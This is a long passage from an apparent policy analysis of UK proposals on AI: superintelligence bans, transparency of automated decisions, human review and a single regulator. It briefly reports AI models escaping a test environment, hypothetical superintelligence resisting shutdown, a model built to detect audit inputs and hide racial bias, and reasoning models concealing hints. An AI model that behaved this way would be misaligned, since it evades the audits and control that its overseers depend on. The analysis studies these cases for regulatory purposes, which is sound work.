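A ban could also lead to deaths if it delayed medical research. Yampolskiy answered that "narrow" systems, which do one job, could provide many of the benefits. His example was Google DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins, which won a Nobel prize. But Leahy and Alfour acknowledge in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for ControlAI, that mathematicians increasingly use AI agents and that AI does most software development tasks. General systems are already useful in ways that narrow ones may not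 be, which is another reason to ban only the general systems that people cannot control.

### Can a law define superintelligence before it exists?

It is hard to write a ban that meets the Convention's requirement that laws be clear, because developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. If the committee's ban applied to "development" without requiring intention or recklessness, a company could be guilty of creating something it had not foreseen. Sobel's bill partly avoids this problem by including that requirement, and by requiring ministers to set up a self-reporting scheme so that companies are not afraid to disclose accidents.

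Yampolskiy suggested identifying general systems by their training data. A general system needs data on almost everything, while a biology tool might need only DNA sequences. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, but the test would flag the models behind today's chatbots.

A similar argument has begun in the United States, where in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI (ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026)). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

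The British committee's wording has the same weakness. The OpenAI models that escaped their test environment arguably had some "capacity to evade effective human control", so a strict reading might cover them. The models would probably not meet the main definition in Sobel's bill, because breaking into one company is far less than making the police and the army ineffective.

His definition is harder to test, though, because no laboratory can safely let a system try to defeat the British state. The bill's precursor skills are much easier to measure, but useful products like the Bristol firm's security tool have them too. The main difficulty with any ban is that a test regulators can run will probably catch some useful systems, while a definition limited to catastrophic ones may be impossible to apply until it is too late.

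Licensing would avoid some of this difficulty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three American proposals under which a new regulator would evaluate advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. One of the proposals would require approval before any release. A regulator with this power could reject a model whose developer had not shown that it was controllable, without having to decide whether it was superintelligent. But to prevent accidents during testing, developers would need approval before they trained the most powerful models or ran them internally. Neither the American bill nor the committee's prior approval scheme would require approval that early.

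### Would a ban in Britain make any difference?

Sobel's bill would apply only to work done at least substantially in the UK. This would affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but its American parent company could move the most advanced research to California. Leahy and Alfour predict a similar response to a ban on new data centres in the United States, and point out that the Chinese company Alibaba is openly trying to build superintelligence.

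The committee's ban on "provision" would also stop foreign companies from supplying these systems in Britain. It would do little to protect against a system that was out of control, since that system could attack British computers from anywhere.

But Britain would also give up little by banning superintelligence itself. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a defence think tank, a nuclear weapon is a tool, whereas a superintelligent system would be an agent that could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. If so, a country that built one would be creating a threat to itself rather than gaining a weapon. Leahy and Alfour support national bans on superintelligence for much the same reason.

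They want limits on precursors, however, to begin only when enough countries have agreed to them. They say it would be "unilateral disarmament" if the United States alone restricted data centres, because computing power and today's AI systems strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. ControlAI's British bill would only monitor computing power, but three months after becoming law it would ban automated AI research and the deliberate improvement of precursor skills, whatever other countries did. Britain may have less to lose than the United States, but the bill is hard to reconcile with their argument. Parliament could solve this by delaying the limits on precursors until other countries accepted similar ones.

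#### Could it lead to a treaty?

ControlAI describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. Its draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and help convene a ministerial meeting every six months. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel accepts that his bill may not produce an agreement by itself, but says it would force the government to face the threat.

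National bans have sometimes spread. In 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban anti-personnel landmines, and most of the world joined the treaty that followed two years later, though the United States, China and Russia did not. The treaty still saved many lives because every country that gave up mines made some people safer. A ban on superintelligence would need wider support, because a single country outside it could endanger everyone by building the technology.

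British rules on embryo research are a more encouraging precedent. In 1990, after an inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, Parliament banned scientists from growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and many other countries adopted the same limit. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath recommended Warnock's approach in the January debate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). But a 14-day limit is clear, and no government thought that growing embryos for longer would give it a military advantage.

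A treaty on superintelligence would need much more checking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement that could delay the technology for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. Britain cannot replace either country. Pinsent Masons thought Sanders's bill was unlikely to get far because it conflicts with the Trump administration's support for AI development.

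Britain can still host the negotiations and offer the AI Security Institute's expertise in testing models. Neither requires a ban at home, but other governments might take a British proposal more seriously if its rules already applied to companies in London. This modest benefit probably justifies a narrow offence of knowingly building or running a system that nobody can control, but it does not justify life sentences for improving security software while American and Chinese companies remain free to do the same.

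## Would people know when AI is used on them, and could they challenge it?

Under the committee's proposals, organisations would have to tell people when AI plays a part in decisions that significantly affect them. The rejected job applicant would then know that the retailer used a screening tool. She would still find it hard to challenge the result, because the notice would not explain why the tool rejected her, and the methods for finding out are often unreliable. Her legal rights also depend heavily on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

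The committee argues that having a "human in the loop" is not enough, and the evidence mostly supports this. Reviewers often accept wrong recommendations from AI, although they do much better when they have their own information and the authority to disagree.

### What would organisations have to disclose?

The committee wants transparency to be compulsory across the AI lifecycle, for developers and vendors as well as deployers. Rijo also quotes a proposed requirement that anyone deploying a system with significant effects on individuals, groups or communities disclose that AI is in use and give a "full and comprehensible explanation" of its purpose.

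Louise Hooper, a Garden Court barrister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that she was fed up with people demanding transparency without defining it. She wanted organisations to disclose that they use AI, what they put into it, what they do with it, and that they test its outputs for human rights breaches.

Each kind of information would help the applicant in a different way. If she learned from her rejection email that software had ranked her application, she could start asking questions. A description of how the tool works might reveal that it compares CVs with those of the retailer's longest-serving staff, a method that an expert could criticise. An explanation of her own result might show that she lost points for an 18-month gap in employment, and she could then reply that she had been on maternity leave.

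The duty Rijo quotes covers notice and purpose, but its wording does not require a reason for each decision. Ravi Naik, the lawyer at the first hearing, thought the reason mattered most. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people need to know why someone reached a decision about them, but not how the technology works in detail. A parliamentary question from November 2024, reproduced by Westminster Brief, asked whether public bodies should have to explain how and why they reached AI-supported decisions without being asked. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* describes a proposed amendment that would have given everyone a right to a personalised explanation of automated decisions.

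The applicant's best evidence for a discrimination claim is the gap between the tool's pass rates for white and Black applicants. Even a good explanation of her own result would leave this out, so the test results on Hooper's list would be more useful.

Disclosure has some risks. If the Department for Work and Pensions published the exact patterns its fraud software looks for, fraudsters could avoid them. This is a good reason to keep some details secret, but not a good reason to avoid telling people already under review that an algorithm picked them. A bigger risk is that notices become meaningless. If every company adds "we may use AI" to its privacy policy, people will ignore it, as they ignore most of the policy. The AI Bill could require the notice to come with the decision.

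### Can anyone explain what a model did?

If a tool adds up points from a short list, anyone can see why a person got their score. More complex models need special techniques to explain their results, and the most common ones estimate how much each piece of information mattered.

One of these is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It starts from the average score and estimates how far each feature moved one person's score up or down, by comparing the model's results with and without that feature across many combinations of the other features. Suppose the average applicant scores 50, the woman scores 38 and the pass mark is 45. SHAP might attribute −9 points to her employment gap, −7 to her postcode and +4 to her qualifications, which add up to the 12 points separating her from the average.

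She would not necessarily have scored 45 and passed with a more typical postcode, because the effect of a postcode may depend on everything else in the CV. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proved that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a complex model would respond to such a change. It also found that running the model again with the change could work better.

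Companies can also manipulate these explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) describes a model that classified people by race but appeared to rely on harmless features when tested with either technique. Both techniques work by feeding a model artificial cases, and this model detected those cases and handled them differently from real people. A vendor's explanation is therefore weak evidence unless someone independent can test the same model.

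Another approach is to find a small change that would have altered the result, such as one more year of retail experience. This is easy to understand and gives people something to act on. But there may be dozens of such changes, and a company could mention the experience and leave out the postcode. The EU's Court of Justice favoured this kind of explanation in a 2025 case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a complex formula was not enough, and suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the outcome. British courts can consider the ruling but do not have to follow it.

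Tools built on language models raise a different problem, because they can produce a fluent reason for any decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

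The same thing can happen in recruitment. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) gave several leading models CVs and realistic details about employers. Interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates, and the models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. The bias ran in the opposite direction to the one in the applicant's case, but a rejected candidate would have found it just as hard to spot.

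Researchers can also look inside a model for the steps that led to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and colleagues, reports satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The work is slow, so a retailer could not do it for 730 rejected applicants.

These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the models and techniques have advanced since then. But for now the law should probably not accept a model's own account of its decision as proof. A right to have the system rerun with one detail changed would be more useful to the applicant. For the most serious decisions, Parliament could go further and require models simple enough to check directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in 2019, pointing out that a few short rules could predict reoffending about as well as a commercial system whose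 workings were secret.

### The law on automated decisions

The old rule on automated decision-making was Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the data protection law Britain kept after leaving the EU. According to Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, it gave people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects. It had exceptions for contracts, legal authority and explicit consent.

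The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this with new articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions taken from 5 February 2026, according to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026). In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox of the law firm TLT describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

| | Before 5 February 2026 | Since then |
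|---|---|---|
| When can a computer alone make a significant decision? | Only under one of the three exceptions | Usually, if the organisation provides safeguards |
| What if the decision uses sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health? | Stricter conditions | Stricter conditions |
| What can the person do? | Ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision | The same, with an explicit duty on the organisation to provide information about the decision |
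| What if a human was meaningfully involved? | The special rules do not apply | The special rules do not apply |
| Who decides what "meaningful" means? | Courts, with guidance from the regulator | The same, but ministers can also make regulations |

Under the old rules, the retailer would have needed the applicant's explicit consent or an argument that automatic screening was necessary for a contract. Now it can generally reject her automatically as long as it meets the four safeguards. Janis Wong of the Law Society told the committee that organisations no longer need individual consent and can justify automated decisions by their legitimate interests. People still have the right to contest a decision and get a human to look at it, so Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch went too far when she said, according to Computer Weekly, that the Act had "decimated people's protections". But organisations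 now have much more freedom to automate decisions, and it is up to the person affected to object.

The rules are looser for the police and the intelligence services. A police force can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as preventing crime, provided someone reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and is meaningfully involved. The equivalent rules for the intelligence services do not cover a decision if a human merely had an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it, which is close to the standard the committee rejects.

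#### What would the committee change?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants clearer law and stronger protection against the misuse of automated decision-making. In particular, it says the "mere presence" of a human does not make their involvement meaningful.

The 2025 Act already requires human involvement to be meaningful, but it does not define "meaningful" beyond requiring organisations to consider how far they relied on profiling. This gives them a reason to add a token reviewer. If a recruiter spends ten seconds on each of the 730 rejections, the work takes about two hours, and the retailer can claim that a human made the decisions. At five minutes each, it would take about 61 hours. In the ten-second case, the applicant gets the safeguards only if she can show that the review was not meaningful, and she did not see it happen. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report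 for London's councils, explains that human review helps determine whether data protection law's rules on solely automated decisions apply, and that organisations may also have to provide it to comply with those rules.

Many employers seem not to realise when their hiring decisions count as solely automated. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes its finding that many of those automating recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this is nationally. An employer that thinks a human is deciding will not offer the safeguards for solely automated decisions. The ICO now expects employers to review their tools for bias every month and tell candidates how to challenge a decision,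 according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

Ministers could do some of what the committee wants without a new Act. If both Houses of Parliament approve, Article 22D lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful involvement and add to the safeguards. They could rule out ten-second reviews or require an explanation of each decision. They could also use this power to weaken the rules, a concern raised in Computer Weekly's article on the bill.

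They could not use it to protect people when a human really did take part. To cover those cases, *The Data Use and Access Bill* (delli Santi, 2025), a briefing for Open Rights Group, proposed extending the rights to partly automated decisions. This would be the most valuable change for the applicant, because she could ask for information without first proving how attentive a recruiter had been. It would also cover much ordinary office work, so Parliament would need to limit it to cases where the software really influenced the outcome.

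### Is a human in the loop enough?

The ICO's *Human review* gives two causes of reviews that are not meaningful. One is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion even when other information shows it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the computer did not flag it. The other is that reviewers cannot interpret the system's output.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Radiologists of all levels were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. No group worked without suggestions, so part of the gap could be because the scans with wrong suggestions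 were harder. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which may have made them more trusting.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing problems. The clinicians' diagnoses were correct 73% of the time on their own, about 76% with help from an ordinary AI model, and about 62% with help from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model raised their accuracy only to about 64%, a difference that could have been due to chance. This weakens the case that explanations will make human review work.

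The closest study to the applicant's case is *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants did too, in 90% of cases at the most extreme. No real jobs were at stake, but a retailer still could not safely assume that its recruiters would correct a biased ranking.

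Other studies are more encouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. So the problem may be that people defer to advice in general, and a wrong recommendation would still be just as harmful.

A field study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that reviewers can catch errors (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. When a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though overruling them could require a supervisor's approval. Staff also had other information, including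 what the caller had told them.

Polish job centres had a very different experience with software that sorted unemployed people into three categories. A 2015 report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, found that staff changed the computer's choice in fewer than one case in 100. This doesn't show how many choices were wrong, since a nearly perfect system would also need few changes. But many staff had little time for each person, so they are unlikely to have checked every result properly.

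The design of the software can also give busy officials a reason to agree with it. According to documents that Privacy International obtained in 2024, Home Office officials could accept an immigration tool's recommendations with a click, but had to explain in writing why they rejected them.

The committee is therefore right that a human's presence alone is not a safeguard. Human reviewers are still useful, because they can notice a maternity leave or a wrong date of birth that the software was never built to consider. The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for EU institutions, calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. An employer could test this by secretly adding some wrong recommendations and counting how many its reviewers catch. Airports already test security staff similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage.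 Such tests would be far better evidence of effective oversight than a job description saying that someone reviews the results, and a code of practice under the AI Bill could require them for high-risk systems.

### The government's algorithm register

Public bodies can already tell people about their algorithms through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing a tool's purpose, data, influence on decisions, human oversight and risks. Anyone can read the published records online. The government introduced the standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in 2024.

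The government's register of automated tools grew slowly at first. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that it had only 33 records in January 2025. By late 2024, the charity Public Law Project had found more than 50 automated tools in the public sector through its own research. The government has published more records since, but nobody has published a reliable total of the tools in use, so a higher number of records would not show that the register was complete.

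Hooper told the committee that the register leaves out some algorithms and that public bodies are not using it properly. Some omissions are deliberate. The rules are compulsory only for central government and some of its agencies. Councils and police forces can choose whether to take part, so the council in the first section's example could run its fraud-detection tool on residents without publishing anything. Departments can also withhold information for reasons such as national security.

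The records can also omit the information people most need, such as the results of the bias evaluation for the prison violence estimator. Because each record describes a tool and not the people it has affected, a prisoner could read the estimator's record without learning how it rated him, and someone under arrest could not tell from the register whether the police had used facial recognition to find them. Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE said police have no duty to disclose that in an individual case.

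Hooper recommended making the standard a legal requirement. This would be a fairly easy improvement, and a bigger one if the law also covered councils and police forces and required bodies to publish test results for different groups. Glitch's *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights* goes further, arguing that public bodies should not use AI without clear limits, scrutiny by regulators and transparency. Neither proposal would help the applicant, who was dealing with a private company.

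### Complaints and compensation

Since 19 June 2026, organisations have had a legal duty to handle complaints about their use of personal data. Littler, an employment law firm, says workers can now complain directly to their employer if they think it has broken data protection law. The applicant could do the same with the retailer, which would have to acknowledge her complaint within 30 days and tell her the outcome. If she was not satisfied, she could go to the ICO. The process is free and doesn't require a lawyer, but it relies on the retailer to investigate itself first.

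The committee wants its proposed regulator to be the central point of contact for concerns about AI, which would at least spare people from working out which body to approach. The committee also wants better routes to redress, but neither its news release nor the report's summary proposes a new right to compensation.

The ICO can fine a company but cannot make it compensate anyone. Data protection law lets people claim for financial loss and distress, but they have to go to court. Naik told the committee that suing a private company over this kind of wrong could cost a seven-figure sum, whereas most people could get legal aid for a claim against the government. He may be too optimistic about legal aid, which is generally means-tested, but claims against private companies are still harder to fund.

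Sharing the cost of suing would help, but the Supreme Court made that difficult in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). It held that data protection law did not allow Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, to claim compensation on behalf of more than four million iPhone users without proving what each had lost. The AI Bill could let a charity or trade union bring one case for all 170 Black applicants the tool rejected, with a fixed sum for each if the court found the screening unlawful. The retailer would then have a financial reason to check its tool, even though no applicant could afford to sue alone.

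Hooper told the committee that AI should be tried first on people with the power to object, such as companies in the commercial courts and people who avoid tax, before it is used on benefit claimants or people who need housing. Lawyers for the first group would soon alert officials to any mistakes the system made.

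## Does Britain need a single AI regulator?

Anyone in Britain with a complaint about AI has to work out which regulator covers it, and sometimes none does. The committee wants an Act of Parliament to create a single, independent AI regulator. The three regulators it asked about this were lukewarm, and one mainly wanted more funding.

A new body would be most useful where no existing regulator has much power, especially over companies that build foundation models. The case is weaker in fields such as medicine, where a regulator already knows the subject. So the best design is probably a regulator that fills the gaps and co-ordinates the others without replacing them. The committee's outline would allow this, but also a much bigger regulator.

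### Who regulates AI now?

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. On 4 February 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned three of them. None could approve or refuse an AI product before its release.

| | Ofcom | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) |
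|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Communications, including online safety | Personal data in every industry | Equality and human rights law |
| Useful powers | Large fines; can ask a court to restrict access to a service | Fines; new powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses | Can demand evidence and enforce the Equality Act |
| Main limit | Covers only certain services and harms | Covers only personal data | Lack of money |
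| Evidence on resources | About 100 technology experts and 60 AI and machine learning experts | Gave no figures, but could do more with more | Budget of £17.1 million, frozen since 2012 |

#### Powers

Early in the hearing, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said he couldn't immediately think of anything that fell outside the three regulators' powers, but he later gave an example. Ofcom has no power over legal false information unless it harms children, and he knew of no other British organisation that had such power. Parliament deliberately left this out of the Online Safety Act, so a new AI regulator could not deal with it either unless Parliament changed its mind.

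William Malcolm of the ICO thought his office had the powers it needed to protect personal data. Its remit includes the training of models, so it has more influence over developers than the other two. But he accepted that foundation models raised open questions. For example, people can ask a company to delete their data, but the company may be unable to remove it from a trained model. The ICO then has to decide whether blocking certain outputs is enough.

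Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the ICO will also be able to make a company pay outside experts to report on how the company built and tested a system. This is close to what the committee wants from an AI regulator, but the power applies only to personal data, and the ICO still could not refuse a product's release.

#### Money

Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that her organisation's main problem was capacity. In 2012 its budget was £17.1 million, the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. The budget has stayed the same since, apart from a small increase due in 2026, while the EHRC has taken on extra work such as gender pay gap reporting. She described this as a 35% cut. If that is how far its spending power has fallen, the EHRC would need about £26 million a year to restore it, about £9 million more than it gets.

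The government had said it would talk to regulators about their future needs before its 2025 spending review, but Stephenson said nobody had this conversation with the EHRC. The head of any public body has a reason to ask for more money, but she gave a good example of how the EHRC uses its funding. An Uber Eats driver could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising Black faces, did not recognise him. He could not have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's support.

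#### Co-ordination

Regulators already work together on some cases. Ofcom was investigating the social network X over its Grok chatbot, including whether the company had properly considered people's privacy, and was working with the ICO on the case. The two regulators also share an office.

The main formal arrangement for cooperation between regulators is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose members are Ofcom, the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. They share knowledge, help companies understand the rules and hold joint events. The EHRC is not a member, although it worked with the forum on a project about fairness in AI.

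Breeze thought four members was "about right" for the forum, partly because a larger group is harder to co-ordinate. That is a sensible reason, but a forum of four leaves out at least nine regulators. Four regulators form six pairs that need to talk to each other, and 13 form 78. With a central body, each of the 13 would need only one regular contact.

### What would the new regulator do?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the regulator to monitor AI harms and be the central point of contact for concerns. It would set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and punish companies that broke the rules. According to Rijo, it would also be able to pull systems off the market.

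The regulator could remove a biased recruitment tool by ordering the vendor to stop selling it and employers to stop using it. If a foreign company ignored such an order, the regulator might need to ask a court to block access to its service, as Ofcom can under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom had never used that power when Breeze gave evidence. Blocking access would not stop people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded, so the regulator would have to act before the model was released.

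The committee says the regulator must be independent. Sobel also wants it to "set policy", which in Britain is usually the job of ministers, who answer to Parliament. Parliament could reconcile independence with accountability by setting rules on which risks are unacceptable and letting the regulator apply them without interference. If the regulator also made the rules, voters would have little say over what companies may do with AI.

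#### What is still undecided?

In its summary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". It recommends a body with its own enforcement powers, although a co-ordinator could fix that problem without power to punish companies. Neither the summary nor the committee's news release explains how this body would share work with the other regulators.

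The retailer with the biased CV-screening tool could face investigations by the EHRC for discrimination, the ICO for mishandling data and the new regulator for breaching the AI Bill, all on the same facts. The Bill would need to specify which regulator leads an investigation and whether a company can be fined more than once.

The committee has not published a budget for the regulator either. Prior approval alone could require the 90 to 270 full-time assessors estimated earlier. If each cost £100,000 a year including overheads, the total would be £9 million to £27 million a year. Monitoring, complaints and court cases would add to that. Fees from applicants could cover some of the cost, but a regulator that relies on fees has to avoid getting too close to the companies that pay them.

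Staffing a single AI regulator may be harder than funding it. Even the low estimate of 90 assessors is more than the number of AI and machine learning experts at Ofcom. The committee's report includes existing regulators' resources and technical expertise among the problems with current protections, and a new body would have the same problems from the start. Putting scarce experts in one place would help them share what they know, but hiring them from Ofcom and the ICO would make those regulators worse at their own jobs.

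### Could the AI Security Institute do the job?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has much of the expertise a regulator would need. The government set it up in November 2023, and it tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting top technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Other countries' institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models.

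But AISI is not a regulator. Its web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) describes it as a research organisation within a government department. AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, and a developer can release a model even if AISI finds a serious problem with it. Ministers would need new legislation to change this. Even after AISI warned the Prime Minister in November 2026 about the loss of human control, his office was still "offering" AISI's expertise to companies.

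Developers have good reasons to accept, since they get expert testing and may prefer to hear about a dangerous fault before criminals discover it. But they can stop co-operating at any time, and a foreign government may also influence their decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that, in September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

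A British law could not stop the White House from making such a request, but it could require developers to give AISI access before selling a model in Britain. A developer would then lose British sales while it waited for American officials. Under the voluntary system, it can start selling in Britain while AISI is still waiting for access.

MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute went further, calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when they cause harm. The group praised AISI's technical skill but said AISI's work was disconnected from regulatory action.

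#### Should AISI get these powers itself?

Giving AISI legal powers would be quicker than building a new organisation, but one disadvantage is that companies may share less with a body that can fine them. In British aviation, one organisation investigates accidents and another regulates airlines, partly so that people will speak openly to the investigators.

The other disadvantage is that AISI deals with only some of the committee's concerns. When ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It tests whether models can help someone hack a network or make a weapon, and is unlikely to examine a recruitment tool that rejects too many Black applicants. Because it is part of a government department, it also lacks the independence the committee wants.

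The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that developers engage with AISI voluntarily and that the institute "has no statutory power". Its full report spends about two pages on AISI, but the summary and news release make no specific recommendation for the institute, such as giving it powers or merging it with the regulator. One workable arrangement would be for the regulator to demand access to a model and ask AISI to test it. AISI could keep its voluntary research separate.

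### The business committee's ten gaps

On 18 November 2026, two months after the human rights report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report on AI safety. It had opened its inquiry with a hearing on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns, and the committee put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials appeared last.

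The business committee makes recommendations on each of its ten gaps, and the list overlaps with the human rights committee's proposals.

| Gap | Closest proposal the human rights committee has publicised |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Risk tiers, but no level of acceptable risk |
| Legal powers to get access to models | Prior approval, which would probably require access |
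| Independent checks on safety claims | Prior approval of high-risk systems |
| Controls on training, containment and use inside companies | Due diligence during development; a ban on very powerful systems |
| Safety evidence before release | Due diligence and prior approval |
| Compulsory incident reporting | General monitoring of harms |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | A regulator that can remove systems from the market |
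| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | None specifically |
| Liability and redress | Better redress, but no new right to compensation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None |

The overlap on access and on the power to halt a system matters because the two committees started with different concerns. The human rights committee focused mainly on people whom AI treats unfairly, and the business committee on hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Both concluded that voluntary testing isn't enough.

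When AISI and a developer disagree about a new model's risks, the developer currently decides whether to release it. For example, AISI might find that the model can break into hospital networks, while the developer's own tests suggest that its safeguards will prevent this. The business committee thinks that government should ultimately decide which risks society accepts, and answer to Parliament for those decisions.

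Its list also covers incidents better. In September, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan what reporting rules applied to events like the Hugging Face break-in and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. But the bill is aimed at attacks on essential services and their suppliers, so it may not cover a developer whose AI attacks someone else.

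In its summary, the business committee asks the government for a strategy that explains how existing, proposed and new laws would work together, but does not call for a single AI regulator. Parliament could therefore fill several of the gaps by giving powers to AISI or an existing regulator. The business committee's report gives stronger support to the powers the human rights committee wants than to the new institution it proposes.

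### How far does the medicines comparison go?

Baroness Chakrabarti told the regulators that nobody would dream of managing without a medicines regulator. She also said the committee had received a lot of evidence in favour of an AI-specific body.

The history of medicines regulation supports her. Thalidomide, a drug that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies worldwide. In 1963 the British government set up a committee to check the safety of new drugs. Like AISI, it had no legal powers, but companies agreed not to sell drugs against its advice. These voluntary checks were a useful start, but ministers did not treat them as permanent, and in 1968 Parliament passed a law requiring licences.

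The comparison with medicines is less helpful on how many jobs one regulator should do. The medicines regulator licenses drugs, but other organisations discipline doctors who prescribe them carelessly, protect patients' records and decide which drugs the NHS should pay for. So a specialist regulator for AI products would not have to take over enforcing discrimination or data protection law. Because the medicines regulator already covers medical devices, including some AI software, a new body that approved all high-risk AI would duplicate part of its work.

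Breeze's comparison of AI with electricity is also compatible with having a specialist regulator, because Britain has Ofgem to regulate electricity suppliers. Similarly, one body could oversee the few companies that supply foundation models, while existing regulators dealt with the hospitals, banks and broadcasters that use them. Breeze said that Ofcom had no powers over companies further up the supply chain and found AISI's help useful for that reason.

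Stephenson points out that AI is not one thing, which is a good reason to doubt that one team of inspectors could understand every use. It is a weaker reason to oppose having one team for foundation models, because their developers face many of the same problems wherever people use the models.

### One regulator, a co-ordinator or more money?

#### A single regulator

A single regulator could take responsibility for uses that nobody supervises properly, such as recruitment. It could approve a CV-screening tool once for the whole country, and rejected applicants would know where to complain. Companies might welcome this too, as Malcolm said some of them complain about regulators' existing advice schemes because they want answers from every relevant regulator at once.

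The main danger is that a regulator with too many duties will neglect some of them. Britain put most financial regulation into one body, the Financial Services Authority, which failed to stop banks taking the risks that led to the 2008 crisis. Parliament split the authority's work between two regulators in 2013. An AI regulator under pressure to prevent a catastrophic cyberattack might neglect a complaint from a woman whose CV was scored badly by an AI system.

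A new body would also take time to build. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, but Ofcom could not enforce the first main duties until March 2025, even though it already had offices, staff and experience of regulating media companies.

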